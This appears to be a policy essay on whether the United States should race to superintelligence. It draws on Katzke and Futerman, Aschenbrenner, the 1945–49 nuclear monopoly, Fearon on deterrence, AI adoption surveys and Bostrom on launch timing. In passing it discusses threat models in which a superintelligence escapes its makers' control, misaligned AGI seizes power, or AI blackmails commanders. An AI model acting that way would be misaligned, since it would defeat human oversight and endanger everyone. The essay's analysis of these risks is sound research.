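Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They then argue that anyone who believes both assumptions has strong reasons not to race.

If an American superintelligence could disarm China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the Americans from building it, perhaps with a limited attack that they hoped would not lead to all-out war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk that China would try to stop it. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or China might expect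 to win, but only if the race were close.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants a two-year lead to leave time for safety, but the more hopeless China's position is, the more reason it has to attack. If China still hopes to win, it has less reason to attack, but the United States then has no time to spare. Better security doesn't remove the dilemma. It can preserve the lead by stopping Chinese spies from copying the American work, but that makes force more attractive to China.

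Katzke and Futerman also argue that the racer's assumptions increase the risk from loss of control, whatever that risk was to begin with. A system that could overwhelm every army would threaten its makers' survival if it escaped. To give its makers a decisive advantage, its abilities would probably have to grow faster than rivals could respond, which would also leave the makers very little time to adapt their methods of control. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that nuclear weapons need human operators, whereas a superintelligence would act on its own.

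A defender of racing has a good reply to part of this. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness of the stakes as something a government either has or lacks, but one government can become aware years before another, and the best time to gain a lead would be before the rival did. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to think a rival might stay unaware, or at least peaceful. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues also allow that a state might risk nuclear war once it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's systems. A government that is relying on its rival's unawareness also should not announce a new Manhattan Project in a public report.

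Even a government that understands the danger to humanity might race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build the system, but it would hold back if it put the chance that China would go ahead at 5%. The decision depends on an estimate of the rival's intentions, and the Allies misjudged Germany's in 1942.

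The example also depends on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Arthur Compton thought extinction was worse, even though he feared a German bomb. In a remark quoted by Katzke and Futerman about the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. On his view, a 10% chance of extinction would be far harder to justify than a 20% chance of subjection.

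### *Against racing to AGI*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a different route to a similar conclusion. By racing they mean letting the wish to reach AGI first drive almost everything a country does about advanced AI. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- misaligned AGI takes power from humans;
- a person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world;
- a state starts a war to keep a rival from getting AGI;
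- rapid change weakens one institution after another until society collapses;
- people hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until nobody is in charge.

Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the risk of a misaligned takeover. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and new habits, which all take time. Governments in a race would also have reason to keep their work secret from the citizens who should be debating it.

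Supporters of racing argue that slowing AI progress would also slow safety work, because researchers learn most by studying the most advanced systems and can use those systems to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that safety work depends on how long researchers have with each generation of systems. If development goes twice as fast, each generation is the most advanced for half as long, and researchers do less safety work with it before a more dangerous one arrives.

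They add that much safety research is useful only to people who can stop. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's systems stay below the highest level of capability it can handle safely. Tests can show that the next system will exceed that level, but the warning is worthless if competition prevents the developer from acting on it.

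This reasoning supports Aschenbrenner up to a point, since a country with a two-year lead can stop more easily than one with a two-month lead. The difficulty with his proposal is that the leader has to race hard for years and then be willing to slow down just when progress is fastest. Rendall and colleagues see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. They note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all federal employees still on probation, which meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety.

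The weakest part of *Against racing to AGI* is its use of payoffs. After allowing for the dangers of a race and for doubts about a decisive advantage, the paper gives a country that holds back a payoff of 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A country that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if the rival also races. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government that took its rival's choice as fixed would still race.

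Their case is stronger than it looks from the numbers. They argue that a country can influence its rival's choice, because racing convinces the rival that it must race too, while a country that holds back can offer cooperation or threaten retaliation. They also mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race made extinction likely enough, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was racing. They do not draw this conclusion, and they take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

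### Dictatorship abroad and at home

Aschenbrenner's best answer to all this is that restraint could also end in permanent disaster, and he does not trust a treaty to prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War because each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country which understood the dangers of superintelligence would want to cheat only if it thought others were cheating, so inspection could work even if it were far from perfect. Their reply assumes that governments fear a race more than they want to win one.

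Aschenbrenner fears that if the Chinese government won, it could permanently impose its own version of the truth on everyone. He cites its mass surveillance, detention of about a million Uyghurs and suppression of freedom in Hong Kong. He admits he does not know what it intends to do with superintelligence. It might leave other countries alone, but he does not want to depend on that.

An American victory might not protect freedom either. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system strong enough to defeat every foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it power over the rest of the United States. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could attempt a coup, which would be much easier than it is now. They suggest that such a system would have to refuse unlawful orders, as good soldiers should. Engineers would need lawyers and political philosophers to help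 work out which orders are unlawful and who may decide, but a secret crash programme would give them little time or access.

Aschenbrenner hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution and let people with very different values flourish. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a society that can correct its mistakes. He also expects anyone with superintelligence to feel a terrible temptation to crush dissent.

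A defender of racing can fairly say that an American monopoly on superintelligence seems less likely to end in tyranny than a Chinese one, because the United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, while China already has one-party rule. But courts and elections protect people only while soldiers, police and officials respect their results. Aschenbrenner fears that in China machines would replace those people and obey a single leader, and the same machines would weaken the American Constitution. His argument therefore gives Americans a reason to decide who may command a superintelligence, and what it must refuse to do, before anyone builds it.

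## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. For four years, from its first test in July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, then the most powerful weapons ever made. Yet the Soviet Union gave up very little in those years, either because the American lead was weaker than it looked or because Americans were unwilling to use it.

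### Few bombs, and few ways to deliver them

The official numbers are in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |

The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher counts of 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948. On either count, the United States had very few bombs for the first half of the monopoly.

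Even these figures overstate what was ready for use. In April 1947, the country probably had the parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) describes how technicians spent days on the final assembly of the Hiroshima bomb, which weighed nearly five tons. Airmen then lowered it into a pit, parked a B-29 above and hoisted the bomb aboard. An ordinary B-29 could not hold it, and as late as 1948 the air force had only about thirty modified to do so.

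The crews were not ready either. In January 1949, General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his own account, no aircraft finished the mission as planned.

Very few people knew how weak the force was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him saying that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

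According to Moody, the United States decided to build a strong atomic striking force only at the end of 1947, and tight budgets then slowed the work. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the start of production of the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, five months before the monopoly ended.

### What an atomic attack would have achieved

In September 1945, the army's air planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The country then had material for one or two. General Groves, who still ran the Manhattan Project, thought the request was excessive.

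*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that American planners saw the atomic bomb as a more powerful means of doing what bombers had done to Germany and Japan, not as a new kind of weapon. Under Pincher, a war plan drafted in 1946, American aircraft would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet oil, transport and arms factories, while the United States mobilised for an invasion that the bombing might make unnecessary. In drafting a 1948 plan, Crankshaft, planners considered attacking the Soviet population to break its will, but held back because they did not understand how killing civilians would produce a surrender.

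A committee under General Hubert Harmon examined the question in May 1949. Its report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assesses Trojan, the war plan then in force, which called for opening attacks on 70 target areas, mostly with atomic bombs. The United States had had only 50 bombs the year before. Each B-29 carried one bomb (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*), so the plan also needed many successful flights.

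Harmon's committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought bombing would confirm what Soviet propaganda said about the United States and make most Soviet people more willing to fight. It also thought the attack would not seriously hinder the Red Army's first advance into western Europe. The committee still wanted the bombs used early in a war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

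### Soviet conduct under the monopoly

When the war in Europe ended, the Red Army occupied most of Eastern Europe. Over the next three years, communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary by rigging elections and jailing their opponents or driving them abroad. They seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June, the Soviets cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. Stalin had also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

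Truman responded to the Berlin blockade by supplying the city from the air. He also sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Soviets did not shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without forcing the Western powers out.

So the monopoly did not make Stalin give up anything he already held, though it may have discouraged him from trying to take more. American studies at the time found that his army could easily overrun much of western Europe, and it never tried. But the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war and had other reasons to avoid a new one. The CIA's analysts repeatedly advised that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. If they were right, there may have been no planned invasion for the bomb to deter.

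David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear project, thinks the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also made him less willing to compromise, because he did not want to seem intimidated. This fits the Berlin crisis well, since Stalin put pressure on the city but stopped short of anything that would have started a war. An American threat to destroy Moscow might have been believable if Soviet tanks had been crossing the Rhine, but not in a dispute over who governed Poland.

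### The proposals for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had already written that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first is self-defence. By this standard, almost any rival's arms programme would be grounds for war, and the Soviets could have said the same of the American one.

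The idea reached the president in a milder form. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, led by Karl Compton, reported in December 1947 that offence was the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. It wanted the armed forces to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for Truman's attention and did not argue against them. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, explained in a covering letter that Congress would have to redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order "atomic retaliation" to prevent an attack. Gentile counts this as preventive war, although the board's wording also covered a strike against an enemy who was about to attack.

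Preventive war never became policy. Gentile gives two main reasons: Americans believed that their country should not strike first, and nobody could say whether hostile speeches, the mere possession of a bomb, or something else would justify doing so. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against reading too much into the memoirs, since Truman wrote them after deterrence had become the accepted doctrine, whereas military planning in the 1940s was about winning a war. There was also the practical objection that an attack, if Harmon's committee was right, would have killed millions of people and left western Europe open to the Red Army.

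Between 1945 and 1947, the philosopher Bertrand Russell instead argued, at least in public, that the West should threaten war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected them to give in. The threat would have worked only if Stalin believed it, and his conduct over Berlin suggests that he might have dismissed it as a bluff.

The most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in August that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned his speech. When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described the supporters of preventive war before 1950 as "a very small but earnest minority".

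### The Soviet bomb arrives early

Anyone who wanted to exploit the monopoly needed to know how long it would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the agency's forecasts of a Soviet bomb.

| Date of forecast | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
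| 24 August 1949 | unchanged |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, written for Truman in July 1948, had given mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The analysts' forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they studied the question further.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet supply of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the best ore outside the Soviet Union, and prewar surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. But in early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure had no plausible use except in making uranium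 metal, and the shipments were enough for about 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts worked this out but rejected the implication because they were sure that the Soviets did not have the ore. In fact, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The CIA also based its timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. This ignored a great advantage of coming second, which is knowing that a bomb can be built. The Soviets also had help from captured German specialists, the official American history of the project, and spies.

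Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, was the most important of the spies. He and others gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, spying shortened the monopoly by two or three years, but it would have ended even with perfect secrecy. The Soviets still had to find the uranium, build the reactors and produce the plutonium themselves. Steury notes that in July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed, the CIA's analysts still thought the Soviets had gained nothing from espionage.

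The United States learned of the test from radioactive material in the air over the North Pacific. On 9 September, the CIA's director told Truman that the most likely cause was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Stalin was probably stunned when Truman announced the test two weeks later, because he had not known that the Americans could detect one. *JOE-1* (2009) suggests that he wanted secrecy to avoid giving them a reason to speed up their weapons work. They did speed up in January 1950, when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and by 1953 their stockpile had grown to 1,169 weapons.

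The Allies had greatly overestimated Germany's atomic project, and a few years later the Americans underestimated the Soviet one despite good evidence. This should worry a government that expects to know how far ahead it is in AI.

### Too small a lead, or too little will to use it?

One explanation for the small gains is that the lead was too small and too short to be decisive. This is convincing for the years up to early 1948, when the United States had a handful of bombs and probably could not have delivered them reliably. It is less convincing for 1949, and it does not explain why the United States still did not attack after the monopoly ended, when its arsenal remained far larger than the Soviet one for years.

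The other explanation is that the lead could have been decisive but Americans would not use it. The small stockpile is some evidence for this. In July 1945, Groves expected to have three or four bombs in September alone, yet the country built only seven in all of 1946. Faults in the Hanford reactors partly caused the shortfall, but the United States had also sent its wartime workforce home and cut its military budget. A government trying to dominate the world would have kept the factories running at full capacity. It is uncertain how many bombs it would have needed, because Harmon's committee did not think that even 70 ruined target areas would make the Soviets surrender.

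Both explanations are partly right. Until 1948 the United States could not have won quickly, and afterwards it could have done terrible damage but did not want to. The lack of will probably matters more, because it also helps explain why the country took so long to acquire the means.

If the American lead was too small, a state that gets advanced AI first should not expect to dominate anyone soon. It would need the equivalent of the modified aircraft and trained crews before its rivals caught up. AI might be quicker to deploy than the bomb was, because a developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has, while every bomb needed more plutonium. But a state that stole a model would also need only the computers to run it, whereas the Soviets spent years building an industry after they stole a bomb design.

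If the United States held back because it lacked the will to attack, the monopoly offers little comfort about an AI race. It shows only that one democracy, tired of war, did not use a temporary advantage to attack its rival. Stalin might have behaved differently with the same monopoly, and so might another American president. The temptation could also be greater with AI. Using the atomic monopoly would have meant killing millions of people, which is a large part of why Truman refused. If a superintelligence could disarm a rival without bloodshed, a leader with the same scruples might use it.

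American restraint did not reassure Stalin. He could not know it would last, and he built a bomb as fast as he could. A state that gets advanced AI first and means no harm should expect its rivals to build their own as fast as they can, unless it can give them a better guarantee than its good intentions.

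## Having advanced AI and gaining too little from it

The United States gained little from being the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949, and a country with the best AI might also gain less than it hopes. The strategic form of the shortfall argument is that the country's lead would not let it get what it wants from a nuclear-armed rival. The social form is that its companies and public services would fail to turn capable models into wealth and health. Both outcomes are plausible, but it is much harder to show that either would be an existential risk.

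### Could an AI lead overcome a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear deterrent works if enough of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach the attacker's cities. To defeat it, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all the weapons before the victim could fire them, or shoot down nearly all those the victim fired.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says AI might make this possible. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others with cyberweapons or advanced drones but would still have to respect their nuclear forces, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could ignore even those. The paper suggests that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to others as the Spanish conquerors were to the Aztecs.

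James Fearon makes the opposite case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His main example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. Now nobody can safely invade North Korea, and American superiority in every kind of weapon has not made its government give up its nuclear programme. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, this would not change. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which the weaker side can win if it cares more and will run a greater risk.

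Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where every missile submarine is. Fearon replies that the attacker would also have to destroy all of them at about the same moment, along with the mobile launchers, the bombers and any hidden weapons. If the oceans did become transparent, countries could move their submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

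Mobile launchers survive by moving and hiding. To track them all, an attacker would have to combine readings from many satellites, radars and other sensors. Fearon draws on the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that a defender with enough decoys could make combining these readings too large a calculation for any computer. Fearon adds that a superintelligence could not predict the choices of a general who made them by tossing coins in private, because it would lack the information it needed.

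Missile defence would have to be almost perfect, since a single warhead can destroy the centre of a city. Fearon considers such a defence even harder to achieve than a disarming first strike. The other side can add missiles and decoys, build weapons that change course unpredictably, or stop relying on missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

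Fearon is less convincing about command networks. An attacker who could stop launch orders from getting through would not need to find the weapons first. He expects countries to protect their networks by isolating them more strictly from outside computers and by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, but he says only that he would be surprised if no such method worked. He also has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, except that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser worries. His better point is that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

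Any first strike would also have unknown odds of success. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. This is only an illustration, because the steps in a real attack would not be independent and the attacker could aim several missiles at each target. But as Fearon stresses, nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale. The attacker could not tell whether its true chance was 37% or 97%, and a superintelligence's estimate would rest on simulations that nobody had checked against a real case.

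Fearon's case is strong for countries with large and varied nuclear forces that have time to adapt. It is weaker for a country with a few dozen weapons, even though North Korea is his favourite example. It is also weaker if the attacker moves so fast that the defender learns of the new sensors only when the missiles arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation. If they are right, the defender's countermeasures might come too late.

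Believers in a strategic monopoly can always propose a further invention that defeats the latest countermeasure. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, no policy could protect anyone from it. Racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

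A deterrent could survive and still become more dangerous. Fearon mentions that a country that feared interference with its missiles could programme them before launch and have no contact with them afterwards, but then it couldn't correct a mistake. He expects countries to respond to any threat to their deterrents with new weapons and ways of deploying them, some of which could make war more likely.

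If Fearon is right, a state with the best AI would gain less power over its nuclear rivals than advocates of a race expect. That would be good news for most of humanity, but a serious loss for a country that needed its AI to defend itself or an ally. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting lets China disable American forces in the western Pacific. If the United States had good models but had not yet used them to protect those forces, Taiwan might lose its independence. That would be an existential threat to Taiwan as a nation, but not to humanity.

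### Losing a lead through theft and slow procurement

A lead in AI can run out before the armed forces get any use from it. Suppose a country is two years ahead in AI but takes five years to turn a new model into working weapons. Even if nobody steals the model, a rival that needs three years for the same work will field its weapons at the same time. If the rival's spies copy the model in the first year, the rival will field its weapons first.

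Better models will not necessarily speed up procurement. Fearon imagines an AI system with a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones. People would still have to build the factories, decide how to produce the drones, and work out how soldiers should use them. This would involve thousands of decisions by people who want different things and do not share all they know. He suggests that the country that gains the most militarily from AI may be the one that uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

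Protecting AI models from theft can slow their adoption. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to guard the weights of their most advanced models. They consider patching known flaws in developers' computers a manageable technical task, but they call stopping insider threats and balancing security against productivity "wicked problems", which have no clear solution. If only a few hundred vetted people may use the best model, most of the engineers and officers who could find uses for it will not get the chance.

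Model theft matters much less to the social form of the argument. A country whose model has been copied loses its advantage over others, but it can still use the model to develop medicines or run its hospitals. The exception is theft by terrorists, who could use the model to attack the country.

### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computing, is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving as they find new uses for it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from such a technology by using it throughout the economy, which takes decades. A common view is instead that countries rise by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In Ding's theory, the country that spreads the technology best needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to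 local needs, but it doesn't need to have most of the famous inventors.

Ding's historical cases include the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry and other science-based industries, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many trades. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it put computers to use more widely and trained more people to program them.

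If the theory holds for AI, a country could build the best models and still fall behind one that made better use of slightly worse ones. But a handful of cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as the size of the American market. AI could also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help adapt itself to new uses. An AI system might help a factory owner work out how to rearrange the factory around it, which an electric motor could not do. And the theory concerns economic growth over decades, so it would be little reassurance if a rival gained a decisive military advantage within a year.

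### What companies have gained so far

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 respondents by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents beyond trials. AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. A year earlier, 27% of these companies were scaling them up. Among smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22%.

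Only 37% of respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

Gains could have grown without changing the 37% figure, because a company whose benefit rose from 1% to 4% of earnings would count the same in both years. But the share of respondents that were "high performers", which attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and described its value as significant, stayed at about 6%.

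Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the idea that models are worth little until an organisation reorganises to use them. However, there were only 92 high performers, and well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money. The answers are also respondents' own judgements, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of reorganisation.

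The evidence from software is firmer because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone on a whole task. The table gives the paper's estimates for developers who adopted all the tools.

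| Stage of the work | Output relative to working without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and this human effort is 0.25, which is low. An elasticity of 0 means two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean one can more easily replace the other.

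With an elasticity this low, even unlimited code would raise output by only a limited amount. For a single stage of production that depended equally on code and human review, the increase would be only about 26% if the amount of review stayed the same. AI that could also do the reviewing would remove this limit, so the estimate describes present tools and ways of working and may not hold for future ones.

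Users have gained even less than the number of releases suggests. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps rose overall, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

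Both studies support the claim that capable models don't bring benefits by themselves, but neither shows that the missing benefits will never arrive. They document an economic loss that may be temporary, since 30% more releases is already a sizeable gain.

### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no developer of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. How much danger this puts them in depends partly on whether they have nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed state could deter invasion without AGI, because it could still destroy some of the attacker's cities. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector would be more exposed. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could give other attackers a similar advantage.

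Their economic prospects are less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI turns capital into labour, because many AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce. A country's power would then depend on how many advanced chips it had, and one with few would fall behind even if its people were well educated. Ding's theory is more encouraging because it implies that a country can prosper by using other people's inventions.

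There is some evidence that AI use is spreading beyond the countries that lead in building it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new functions in the Python programming language in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries is shrinking. They also warn that uneven use could widen gaps in skill and income. A country that relies on foreign models also risks the supplier raising prices or withdrawing access.

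Decades of poverty or dependence would be a great misfortune for a country, but not an existential risk. For the risk to be existential, most of the world's people would have to fall permanently under the power of the few states or companies that owned the chips. Slow adoption alone does not explain why nobody could ever reverse this.

### Delay and permanent loss

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) examined what would be lost through delay long before the current generation of AI. It starts from the idea that an advanced civilisation could settle the galaxies around our own and support enormous numbers of people there. Even with only about 10 billion people around each star, every second of delay would lose the chance of more than 10 trillion lives. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

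Bostrom argues the opposite. The stars will last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By this reasoning, failing to gain much from AI for 50 years is trivial if humanity then recovers, and it would be a mistake to take even a tiny extra risk of extinction to avoid that delay.

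Many people reject the assumption that it is good to create as many happy people as possible. Bostrom considered an alternative, the person-affecting view that what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Speed matters much more on this view, because people alive today will die while they wait.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that pursued human goals might cure ageing and most diseases. In his simplest model, people today can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or about 1,400 years if it is successful and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is x, building it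 raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success brought only 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would agree to surgery with a 90% chance of death if they could wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while research makes AI safer. In this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

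(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the answer is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait about nine years, but starting from 5%, they should not wait at all. Waits are usually shorter if life after the launch would be much better, and longer if people care less about the distant future.

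Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Because of this omission, his analysis cannot support the shortfall argument. A delay can be a disaster on the person-affecting view, because more than 60 million people die each year and nothing can bring them back. But it does not permanently reduce what humanity can achieve, so it is not an existential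 risk.

Bostrom worries that a pause meant to be short might become a permanent ban, because people might put off the launch each time the date came round. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one state or an international body controlled the decision. A world that gave up superintelligence for ever might be an example of permanent stagnation, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, though the cause would be refusing to build the technology rather than using it badly.

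### Exposure to other catastrophes

Gaining too little from AI could be an existential risk if humanity needed good AI to survive some other danger. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help people counter new biological weapons and avoid wars. A world that has only weak AI, or that uses strong AI badly, would face these dangers for longer without that help.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by more than other catastrophes lower humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a successful launch would end all the other dangers, which threaten to destroy humanity at a yearly rate h, and safety work reduces the risk from AGI at a steady rate r. The best time to launch is then when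 the risk from AGI has fallen to h / (h + r).

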